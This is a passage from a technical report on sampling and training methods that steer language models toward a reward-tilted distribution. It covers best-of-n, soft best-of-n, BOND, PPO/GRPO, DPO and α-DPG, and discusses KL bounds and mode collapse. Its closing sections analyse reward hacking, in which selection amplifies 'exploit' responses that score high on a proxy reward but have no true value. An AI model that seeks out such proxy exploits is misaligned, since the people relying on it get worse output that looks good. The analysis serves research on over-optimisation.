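In the running example, best-of-n returns the rare type whenever at least one draft is of that type, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n. Best-of-n needs about 693 drafts to match the tilted distribution's probability of 0.50. Its probability of returning the rare type doesn't depend on how much larger that type's weight is. If the weight were 2 instead of 1,000, the tilted distribution would return the rare type only 0.2% of the time, but best-of-693 would still return it about half the time.

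Raising n further changes the distribution that best-of-n samples from. At n = 5,000, best-of-n returns the rare type with probability 0.993, while soft best-of-n gets closer to its fixed target of 0.50.

### Distance from the base model

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is the average of log(n·F^(n−1)) over winners. The winner's F is the largest of n uniform random numbers, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. This gives

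KL = log n + (n−1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula depends only on n, not on the reward or the model. It gives a divergence of 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly as n rises.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression, which researchers have often treated as exact, is only an upper bound for a language model, whose responses are discrete. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely responses, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better one, so the divergence approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69 and can't exceed it. At n = 10 the divergence is 0.685, while the formula gives 1.40, and the gap grows without limit as n increases.

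The bound is tight when repeated drafts are unlikely. If no response has a base probability above δ, the bound is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 for δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 16. The bound is loose when n is large compared with 1/ε, where ε is the base probability of the highest-scoring response. The error is then roughly log(nε) or more. This can easily happen with short factual questions. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B IT, a Google model, for the capital of France and used the response's log-probability as the reward, the bound was already too high at about 20 drafts.

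Tied rewards have a similar effect. In the running example, every response of the rare type has the same reward, so best-of-693 with random tie-breaking has the same distribution as π_β. Its divergence from the base model is 2.76, but the formula gives 5.54.

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the winner's base probability ε_n, which the user can calculate:

(1−ε_n)^n · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε_n) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε_n)^n] · log([1−(1−ε_n)^n]/ε_n)

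In the two-response example with n = 10, the estimate is 0.687, close to the true 0.685. They conjecture that the estimate never falls below the true value on average. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this, but the conjecture is unproven. Published plots that use the standard formula may overstate best-of-n's distance from the base model and so make it look less efficient than it is.

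### Comparing the two at equal KL

The tilted distribution has the highest average reward of any distribution at the same KL divergence from the base model. Best-of-n can at most match that average, and the gap depends on how the rewards are distributed.

Take rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model. Best-of-n then has an average reward of n/(n+1). The tilted distribution with strength λ has average reward and divergence

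mean = 1/(1−e^(−λ)) − 1/λ

KL = λ·mean − log((e^λ−1)/λ)

Best-of-4 has a mean of 0.80 at a KL divergence of 0.636. The tilted distribution reaches the same divergence at λ ≈ 4.9, where its mean is 0.804.

Suppose the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying this distribution by exp(λr) and renormalizing raises its mean by λσ² and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence is λ²σ²/2, so the tilted distribution's gain in average reward is σ√(2·KL). The gain of best-of-n is the expected maximum of n draws from the original distribution, minus its mean. The table compares the two methods at equal KL and gives the gains for normally distributed rewards in units of σ.

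| n | KL | Uniform: best-of-n mean | Uniform: tilt mean | Bell curve: best-of-n gain | Bell curve: tilt gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.9901 | 0.9901 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

With uniform rewards, the difference quickly becomes negligible as n grows. The reward r equals its own rank F, so the tilted distribution has F in the exponent where best-of-n has log F. When F is close to 1, log F is almost the same as F − 1, and for large n nearly all selected samples have F close to 1. With normally distributed rewards, the tilted distribution's advantage in mean reward grows from 0.06σ at n = 2 to 0.20σ at n = 1,000.

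The uniform case also describes win rates. A method's win rate is the probability that its response scores higher than a fresh base-model response. This equals the average of F over the method's responses. Gui and colleagues show that, when rewards are continuous and ties don't occur, the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is π₀·exp(cF), normalised, for some constant c. At a divergence of 0.636, the highest possible win rate is 80.4% and best-of-4 achieves 80.0%, for any continuous distribution of rewards. The paper calls best-of-n "essentially optimal" in this sense.

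A method that is best on win rate isn't necessarily best on average reward, because average reward also depends on the size of the wins, not just how often they happen. With normally distributed rewards and a divergence of 0.636 from the base model, the distribution tilted by r has a higher average reward than best-of-4 (1.13σ above the base model, against 1.03σ) but a lower win rate, at 78.7%.

Two methods can also score almost equally while producing different responses. Beirami and colleagues describe a model with three possible responses, which, ordered from worst to best, have base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The table shows best-of-4 and the distribution with the highest win rate at the same KL divergence, 0.445.

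| | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% | 71.7% |
| Highest win rate | 4.1% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 72.4% |

Best-of-4 returns the worst response about one-fifth as often, but it also returns the best one less often. A user who cares mainly about avoiding bad responses might prefer best-of-4 despite its slightly lower win rate.

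Beirami and colleagues also consider a rule that keeps drawing drafts until one's reward reaches a threshold. If the threshold admits the top share q of base responses, the KL divergence is log(1/q), the win rate is 1 − q/2, and the average number of drafts is 1/q. At a divergence of 0.636, the win rate is only 73.5%, so this rule is less efficient in KL terms than best-of-4. But it makes better use of computation, since an average of four drafts gives a win rate of 87.5%, at a divergence of 1.39.

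All these comparisons take the reward as given. Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, according to other recent theory, best-of-n is statistically suboptimal and vulnerable to flaws in a learned reward model.

### Equivalence for long responses

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, claim a more general equivalence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution. They assume that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution, and that the total reward is a sum of token rewards. For a response of m tokens, they set n = exp(mδ), where δ is a fixed KL budget per token. They then prove that

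KL(best-of-n‖π_β) / m → 0 as m → ∞

where π_β is the tilted distribution with a KL divergence of mδ from the base model.

The proof uses the fact that if a distribution has the same KL divergence from the base model as π_β, its KL divergence from π_β is λ times its shortfall in average reward relative to π_β. For best-of-4 with uniform rewards, this divergence is 4.9 × 0.004 ≈ 0.02, so best-of-4 and π_β are almost the same distribution. Yang and colleagues show that when tokens are independent, the reward shortfall per token approaches zero as responses get longer.

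This result is weaker than it may seem because of the division by m. If each token's reward is normally distributed, so is the total, and the earlier table applies at any length. The KL divergence between best-of-n and the equal-KL tilt is then 0.11 at n = 4 and 0.67 at n = 1,000. This divergence keeps growing, roughly as half the logarithm of the length, and only the divergence per token goes to zero. The two distributions therefore agree on average reward per token but can differ more and more over complete responses.

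Another difference is that, under these assumptions, the tilted distribution still draws each token independently, but best-of-n doesn't. Yang and colleagues give an example in which best-of-n chooses between two drafts of two tokens each, and the highest-scoring token appears in each position 33% of the time. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both 11% of the time, but it does so only 8% of the time because a draft with one high-scoring token can often win without a second.

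Another limitation is that the required number of drafts, n, grows quickly with response length. With δ = 0.11, the value in one of the paper's illustrations, a 10-token response needs about 3 drafts and a 100-token response needs about 60,000. In practice, people rarely increase n this way. Rewards from a reward model are also generally not sums over tokens.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local terms. They still divide the KL divergence by the length and let n grow exponentially. They also identify when the two distributions are exactly equal for continuous rewards. Two tilts of the same base model coincide only if their exponents differ by a constant, so the condition is

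λ·r = (n−1)·log F + constant

The reward must therefore be distributed like a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of a uniform random number. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that if a model has only d equally likely responses, with rewards of this form, the KL divergence from best-of-n to the tilt is about n/(8(n−2)d²). For n = 10 and d = 100, this is about 0.000016.

This condition may also help explain a numerical result from Yang and colleagues. For randomly generated models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible responses, the divergence between the two distributions never exceeded 0.01 for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 responses, it was below 0.5. Their rewards are logarithms of probabilities. If they generated those probabilities by normalising uniform random numbers, the rewards would have almost exactly the form that makes the two distributions equal.

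### The matching temperature

Faria and Smith translate n directly into a temperature. They model a prompt's rewards as a mixture of two bell curves, a pattern they saw with all three of their reward models, and keep only the one that dominates the upper tail. For a single bell curve, their formula is

β*(n) = σ / [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n))]

With two bell curves, σ is the standard deviation of the dominant one, and n is the expected number of drafts that come from it. For large n, the expression in square brackets approximates the most likely value of the highest reward, in standard deviations above the mean. The formula sets the peak of the tilted distribution's rewards at that value.

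For n = 100, β* is 0.42σ. The table compares best-of-100 with two tilted distributions, one at this temperature and one with the same KL divergence as best-of-100. Rewards are in standard deviations above the base model's average.

| | Best-of-100 | Tilt at β*(100) | Tilt at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.69 |
| Average reward | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.69 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
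| KL from base model | 3.62 | 2.80 | 3.62 |
| Share of responses above 4 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 9.5% |
| Share of responses below 1 | 0.000003% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

At β*, the reward distributions of best-of-100 and the tilted model peak at the same reward, but best-of-100 has a higher average reward and lies farther from the base model. Its rewards are also much less spread out, and their spread shrinks further as n rises, while the tilted distribution's spread stays at σ. Faria and Smith acknowledge this mismatch in variance. Because its rewards are more spread out, the tilted distribution returns extremely high-scoring responses about 16 times as often as best-of-100, but it also returns a mediocre response about one time in twelve, which best-of-100 almost never does.

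Converting n into a tilt strength β also requires knowing how the rewards for that prompt are distributed, especially near the top. With bell-curve rewards, going from 100 to 1,000 drafts raises β at equal KL by only 28%. With uniform rewards, β at equal KL is about n + 1 for large n, so the same change raises it tenfold.

### Choosing n at random

Best-of-Poisson comes closer to the tilted distribution by varying the number of drafts. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduced it. The method works as follows:

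1. It draws a number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.
2. It generates n′ + 1 drafts from the base model.
3. It returns the draft with the highest reward.

If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, averaging the best-of-n densities over n′ gives an output density of

Σ_k [e^(−μ)·μ^k/k!] · (k+1)·r^k = (μr + 1)·e^(μ(r−1))

The tilted distribution's density is proportional to e^(λr). Best-of-Poisson therefore has the right exponential form, apart from the factor μr + 1.

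Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at equal average reward, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model exceeds the tilted distribution's by at most 0.007. For ordinary best-of-n, the excess is largest at n = 3, where it is about 0.023. At an average reward of 0.80, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.636, while best-of-Poisson and the tilted distribution both have about 0.617. Best-of-Poisson uses slightly more drafts at that reward, an average of 4.7 instead of 4.

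A small change removes the remaining error. Suppose the method draws n from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, draws again if the result is zero, and then runs best-of-n without adding a draft. The output density becomes

Σ_{n≥1} [e^(−λ)·λⁿ/n!]/(1−e^(−λ)) · n·r^(n−1) = λ·e^(λr)/(e^λ−1)

This is exactly the tilted distribution. The average number of drafts is λ/(1−e^(−λ)), the same as for rejection sampling on this problem.

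Both versions depend on uniform rewards. Khalaf and colleagues regard this assumption as mild, because replacing each reward by its rank F makes the rewards uniform. But the replacement also changes the target to π₀·exp(λF), normalised, which has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence but can be far from π₀·exp(λr). For example, if r follows a bell curve, the weight exp(λr) has no upper limit, while best-of-Poisson can make a response at most μ + 1 times as likely as it is under the base model. Users who want the best win rate for a given KL divergence can use best-of-Poisson, but those who want the size of the reward to count need one of the other samplers.

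### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n generates n drafts for every response it returns. Because the distribution of the returned responses has a known formula, researchers can instead train a model to produce similar responses with one draft each.

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, trains a model π to minimise a weighted average of two KL divergences. It reduces the first, KL(best-of-n‖π), by fine-tuning π on winning drafts, which encourages π to cover every kind of response that best-of-n produces. It reduces the second, KL(π‖best-of-n), by policy gradient with a reward based on log F, which encourages π to avoid responses that best-of-n rarely produces. Minimising the second alone can make the model's responses too similar to one another.

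BOND estimates F for a response by comparing its reward with those of a few base-model responses to the same prompt. Errors in this estimate matter more as n grows, because the target contains the factor F^(n−1). At n = 16, an estimate that is 10% too high makes the response's target weight about four times too large.

Sessa and colleagues tested the method on XSum, a news summarisation task, and estimated F from 16 base-model responses per prompt. For n = 4, 8 and 16, giving equal weight to the two divergences kept both low, while minimising only one left the other higher. Equal weights also raised the average log F about as much as the policy gradient alone did.

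A repeated version avoids choosing n in advance. Taking the best of two responses that are each a best-of-n winner is the same as taking the best of 2n original drafts, so the method trains a model to imitate best-of-2, uses the result as the new base model, and repeats. Ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024, although each round compares only two responses. On XSum, the average reward kept rising with this version but levelled off in the runs with fixed n. The trade-off between log F and KL divergence was essentially the same. As with best-of-n, the target changes as n grows, so the user has to decide when to stop.

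BoNBoN, the training method of Gui and colleagues, uses the worst of the n drafts as well as the best. The formula for best-of-n determines how strongly the trained model should prefer one to the other. Compared with the base model, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by n·F^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor is higher for the best draft than for the worst by an average of

(n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

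For n = 8, the gap is about 18. Training can aim for this value, whereas only pushing the two probabilities apart would have no natural stopping point.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with n = 8 on single-turn conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used response length to measure unintended change. For a given change in length, BoNBoN had a much higher win rate against the base model than the other training methods they tried. However, a model that matches best-of-n on length and win rate may still differ from it in other ways.

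## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning also trains a model to give a good response in a single draft. With a KL penalty, it maximises the objective from the start of the report:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β)

A perfect optimiser that could choose any distribution would therefore reach π_β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the identity also implies that, among the distributions a more limited network can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest KL(π‖π_β). A rising J doesn't show how much of this divergence remains, since that requires an estimate of log Z, such as the bounds from sequential Monte Carlo.

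### One policy-gradient update

Write π_θ for the current model, where θ stands for its weights. One update has five steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each response a reward r(y).
3. The training program subtracts the KL term, which gives R(y) = r(y) − β·log[π_θ(y)/π₀(y)].
4. It subtracts a baseline B, which gives the advantage A(y) = R(y) − B.
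5. It moves the weights in the direction A(y)·∇log π_θ(y), averaged over the responses. Here ∇log π_θ(y) is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest.

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The baseline is meant to reduce noise, and if it doesn't depend on the response, it leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇log π_θ(y) averages to zero over the model's own responses. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) lists several choices of baseline, including a constant, the prediction of a second network, and the average R of the other responses in the batch.

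The table works through four responses with β = 0.1 and the last of these baselines.

| Response | Reward | log[π_θ/π₀] | R | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| C | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| D | 0 | −1.0 | 0.10 | 0.58 | −0.48 |

A and B earn the same reward, but A has a smaller advantage because it is already 7.4 times as likely under the current model as under the base model. If the model had reached π_β, log[π_θ/π₀] would equal r/β − log Z for every response, so R would always be β·log Z. Every advantage would then be zero, and the weights would stop changing.

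### How PPO and GRPO differ

Generating responses takes a lot of time, so PPO takes several steps on each batch. The batch then comes from a slightly older model, π_old. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability under π_old, and maximises the sum over tokens of

min{ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A}

where clip keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad response brings none once its probability has fallen by 20%. The limit starts afresh with each batch, so it doesn't keep the model near π₀ over a long run. Only the KL penalty does that.

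PPO usually takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the critic with the average reward over a group of responses to the same prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues note that this baseline is biased because the average includes the response being scored. The bias only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is ¾ for the four responses above. The original GRPO also rescales the advantages within each group, but some later versions omit this step.

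*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that some common ways of coding the KL penalty don't produce the intended gradient. One popular low-noise estimate is u − log u − 1, with u = π₀(y)/π_θ(y). Its average over the model's responses is KL(π_θ‖π₀), but its gradient on a fixed batch averages to the gradient of KL(π₀‖π_θ), the divergence in the other direction.

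GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write that GRPO may have used the other direction by accident. They show that the optimum is then

β·π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add to one. With pass-or-fail rewards, this is still a tilted distribution, since all correct responses share one factor and all incorrect ones another, but the strength changes. If the base model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.1, the intended penalty has an optimum with 99.96% correct responses, and the swapped one has 91%. With graded rewards, the optimum is no longer a tilted distribution of the usual form.

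### Lost diversity in trained models

Researchers often measure diversity by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. With a pass-or-fail reward, tilting raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the pass@k of π_β can't be lower than the base model's for any k. If a trained model's pass@k is lower than the base model's, the trained model isn't sampling from π_β at any temperature.

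Kruszewski and colleagues saw this in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. GRPO without a KL penalty raised pass@1 well above the base model's, but the base model had overtaken it by pass@16. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy, while others that the base model sometimes solved went unsolved in 256 attempts. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. With a fairly strong penalty (β = 0.1), only three problems became unsolvable, but fewer became easier than without the penalty.

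The penalty doesn't always help this much. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that pass@k declined significantly both with the usual penalty and without one.

Entropy is a less reliable measure, because it also falls when a model stops making mistakes. Suppose a base model spreads 10% of its probability evenly over 10 correct answers and 90% evenly over 1,000 wrong ones. Removing the wrong answers lowers the entropy from 6.8 to 2.3 nats without favouring any correct answer over another. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes this distinction and proposes penalising only the divergence between the two models' distributions over correct responses. On mathematics problems, this penalty outperformed an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

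The evidence is mixed for learned reward models. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with GRPO and tested it on creative questions. The score for variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, the score for variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497, and the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed (4.01 to 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.25).

### Why training misses the target

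The usual explanation is the direction of the divergence. Suppose a model drops part of the target, with total probability p, and keeps the rest in the right proportions. Then the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_β), is log[1/(1−p)], so J falls by β·log[1/(1−p)]. With β = 0.001, dropping 90% of the target lowers J by 0.0023, less than the gain from raising accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. The forward KL, KL(π_β‖π), would be infinite. People describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking because a model can do well by covering only some of the target's modes, or clusters of probable responses.

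GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this explanation fails if the model is flexible enough. Both divergences are zero only when the model matches the target, and in their simulations a flexible distribution fitted a target with several peaks equally well in both directions. They attribute the lack of variety to the target itself. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so even a model that fits π_β perfectly will give almost no variety. If two responses have equal rewards, their probability ratio stays what it was under the base model, whatever the value of β, so a rare correct answer remains rare relative to a common one.

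This argument is convincing for graded rewards, where small differences in score are common. It explains less about pass-or-fail rewards, because the target then preserves the base model's variety among correct answers. An experiment in the same paper shows this limitation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. With penalties between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. The target also favors 1, so any run that settled on 2 went against it.

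The network's limits can cause such collapse. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. In the trained model, each token depends only on the one before it, so the model can't reproduce the base model's distribution over the nine valid sequences. The base model produces a valid sequence 35% of the time. At λ = 5, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at λ = 10 it puts 97% on a single sequence.

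Dymetman emphasises that the same restricted model can get much closer to the base model's valid sequences. At high λ, its total variation distance from them is about 0.67, but about 0.37 is possible. However, better coverage comes with lower validity here. The restricted model that minimises the forward KL produces valid sequences only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model.

A network may fail to reach the target even if it can represent it. When Dymetman removed the restriction, training from the base model at high λ still collapsed, although the gradients were exact. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate λ reduced the collapse considerably.

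One reason is that a model learns only from responses it samples. In the running example, where the rewarded type has probability 0.001, a group of eight responses contains that type 0.8% of the time. Otherwise all the rewards are equal, so the group gives no information about which response is better.

The same effect favours common correct answers over rare ones. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails. Removing the failures would leave the ratio between the two answers' probabilities at 3 to 1. Now suppose the model has one adjustable score per response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Policy-gradient training with small steps and no KL penalty at first raises the common answer's score three times as fast as the rare one's, because the model samples it three times as often. By the time 98.7% of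 responses are correct, the ratio has grown to 21 to 1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on similar grounds that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure, weakly when β is small. In the example, with β = 0.001 and a ratio of 21 to 1, the KL term favours the neglected answer by only 0.002.

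Correcting such a small difference can take much longer than learning to earn the reward, so a run that stops when the reward levels off may end before the correction is complete. The evidence for this is indirect. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that, without a penalty, diversity keeps declining throughout training. The stopping point then determines how much diversity remains.

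Sharing one set of weights across all prompts is another compromise, because an update that helps on one prompt can hurt performance on another. The Lean results are consistent with this, since some problems became easier while others became unsolvable. But collapse on each problem separately could produce the same pattern, so the results don't show that sharing weights was the cause.

Many runs have no finite-temperature target. The Lean experiments, for example, set β to zero by default, following earlier work on reasoning. With β at zero, an optimal policy produces only top-scoring responses. If several responses tie for the top score, as correct answers do under a pass-or-fail reward, any mixture of them is optimal, including one that always gives the same answer.

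A small positive β removes the tie, but its numerical value is hard to interpret. If the base model succeeds with probability p, the tilted distribution succeeds with probability

p·e^λ / (1 − p + p·e^λ)

Dymetman calculates that a 90% success rate requires β ≈ 0.23 when p = 0.1 and β ≈ 0.45 when p = 0.5. He suggests choosing the success rate and deriving β from it. At β = 0.001, the target is practically the base model with its failures removed, so the penalty has little effect on accuracy and mainly determines how the model should divide probability among correct answers.

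### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at π_β without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as the best-known of the methods that go directly from preferences to a trained model. It starts by solving the definition of π_β for the reward:

r(y) = β·log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)] + β·log Z

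The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so log Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers y to y′ becomes

σ( β·log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)] − β·log[π_β(y′)/π₀(y′)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO puts π_θ in place of π_β and adjusts the weights to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If people prefer y to y′ 73% of the time, the difference inside σ should be 1. With β = 0.1, the trained model must then raise the odds of y against y′ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

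A sufficiently flexible network would reach π_β if it had unlimited comparisons that followed the Bradley–Terry model and covered all responses. Real data do not cover all responses, and a pair may appear only once. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so the fit has no natural stopping point. Because the loss depends only on this relative probability, both responses can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then moves to responses that nobody compared.

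### Training to match the target directly

Some methods replace the reverse KL with a divergence that penalises the policy more heavily for missing responses. The simplest is weighted imitation. Jiao and colleagues propose drawing responses from the base model and maximising the average of exp(r/β)·log π_θ(y), which minimises KL(π_β‖π_θ). This needs no policy gradient, but the training set must contain the responses that are likely under π_β.

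Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises the same divergence with samples from the current model. It weights each response by p(y)/π_θ(y) − 1, where p is the target, so training strongly raises the probability of responses that the model produces too rarely. Kruszewski and colleagues extend this to a family of divergences indexed by α, from 0 (forward KL) to 1 (reverse KL). Their target is the base model with incorrect responses removed. Reverse KL doesn't work with that target because the divergence is infinite for any model that can produce an incorrect response.

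Their method, α-DPG, replaces the reward with (p/π_θ)^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10. The table shows its value in four cases.

| Response | α = 0.999 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 16 times too rare | 0.003 | 7.0 |
| Correct, at the right frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 16 times too common | −0.003 | −0.875 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The method is almost the same as ordinary training on a pass-or-fail reward at α = 0.999, but at α = 0.25 it discourages an overused correct proof nearly as much as a wrong one.

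In the Lean experiments, α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods and beat the base model at every k. Its pass@1 was well above the base model's but below that of GRPO without a penalty. At α = 0.999, the method generally did better than GRPO across k. GRPO with β = 0.1 also avoided most of the loss. These results cover only one model and one task.

Other methods borrow a loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which aim to produce objects in proportion to a reward. Applied to the tilted distribution, the loss is the square of

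δ(y) = log Z_φ + log π_θ(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β

where Z_φ is a learned estimate of the partition function. If δ is zero for every response, then π_θ = π_β. *FlowRL* (2025) brought this approach to reasoning models, starting from a target proportional to exp(λr).

The squared loss looks different from a policy gradient, but on fresh samples from the model it gives almost the same update. The gradient of δ² is 2δ·∇log π_θ(y), and δ equals

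−(1/β) · ( r(y) − β·log[π_θ(y)/π₀(y)] − β·log Z_φ )

The expression in brackets is the advantage from the five-step update, with β·log Z_φ as the baseline. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that FlowRL still minimises the reverse KL and so can still drop modes. The match with the five-step update supports this criticism. Comparing FlowRL with GRPO at β = 0 mixes two changes, since FlowRL also has a finite temperature.

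*GFlowRL* (2026) identifies the learned partition function as the weak point. The network that learns it starts from random weights, while the language model needs only small changes, so the network adds noise and can make training unstable. GFlowRL instead estimates the partition function Z from the group of responses that training already generates. According to the paper, this method matches or improves on FlowRL where FlowRL converges, and also converges on noisier tasks such as red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

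GX-Chen and colleagues keep the reverse KL and change the target instead. For every response above a chosen reward threshold, they replace the reward with

r(z) + β·(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

where z is one fixed high-reward response. Multiplying π₀(y) by the exponential of this reward divided by β gives the same value for every such y, so all good responses become equally likely under the target. On the task with answers 1 and 2, many runs then produced both almost equally often. On the creative questions, the number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14, against 3.88 for a comparable method without the change, and the score from a separate reward model rose from 1.28 to 1.45. Variety in meaning did not improve (0.186 against 0.192). The new target also discards the base model's judgement of which high-scoring responses are plausible.

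### Paying once or paying at every prompt

Training is a form of amortised inference. Most of the computation is done once, during training, and each later response takes a single draft, while a sampler has to repeat its computation for every prompt.

Each Lean run used 200 updates with 512 responses per update, or 102,400 responses in all. If learning from a response takes about three times as much compute as generating it, a whole run takes roughly as much compute as generating 410,000 responses. A sampler that uses 64 drafts per prompt generates 63 more than the trained model, so the two methods use equal compute after roughly 6,500 prompts, ignoring proof checking. Training would therefore use less compute for a popular service, which would pass that number quickly, while sampling would use less for a researcher with a few hundred hard problems.

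Reinforcement learning can also be combined with exact sampling, so that the trained model generates drafts and the sampler corrects them. Each draft has weight π₀(y)·exp(r/β)/π_θ(y), and rejection sampling needs an average of max_y π_β(y)/π_θ(y) drafts per sample. A well-trained model can make this number small. But if even one response is 1,000 times less likely under the trained model than under the target, the sampler needs an average of at least 1,000 drafts per sample, even if the model is accurate on all other responses.

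## Why an imperfect reward fails differently under each method

When the reward is only a proxy, a high score can come from a good response or from a scoring error, and any method that favours high scores favours both. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The methods differ in which errors they find, how strongly they amplify them, and how extra compute changes the result.

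### Compute and tilt strength

Compute and tilt strength are different, though discussions of over-optimisation often treat them as the same thing. To see the difference, suppose a base model gives three types of response.

| Type | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 2 | 0 |

The average true reward is the probability of a good response. Best-of-n returns a good response if the drafts include at least one good response and no exploit, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ. This peaks at 94.8% for n = 44, falls to 36.8% for n = 1,000 and then tends to zero. The number of drafts sets both the compute and the strength of the tilt, so a user can't raise one without the other.

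Soft best-of-n has a separate temperature. With the tilt strength fixed at λ = 5, it returns a good response 10% of the time with one draft, 88% with 44 drafts and about 55% with 1,000. As n grows further, the figure approaches 39%, the value under the exact tilted distribution. A fixed β therefore guarantees only that the output's true reward settles at the target's, not that more compute helps. In this example, the target is already over-optimised. Sampling with 44 drafts is less accurate than exact sampling but gives better results because the pool rarely contains an exploit.

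In training, more steps usually mean a stronger tilt. An idealised update, known as the natural policy gradient, shows why. Each small step multiplies the probability of every response by the exponential of its advantage times the step size, then renormalises. If the step sizes add up to s, the model after those steps is a tilted distribution with strength

λ(s) = (1 − e^(−βs))/β

The strength of the tilt grows at first in proportion to s and levels off at 1/β. Without a KL penalty, it equals s, so it keeps growing. Stopping such a run early gives a weaker tilt, much as choosing a smaller n does in best-of-n. Real training doesn't follow this path exactly, partly because ordinary policy gradients change common responses faster than rare ones.

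### The covariance identity

A short derivation shows when a stronger tilt stops helping. Write t(y) for the true reward and E_λ for an average under the tilted distribution with strength λ. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is E_λ[r], so

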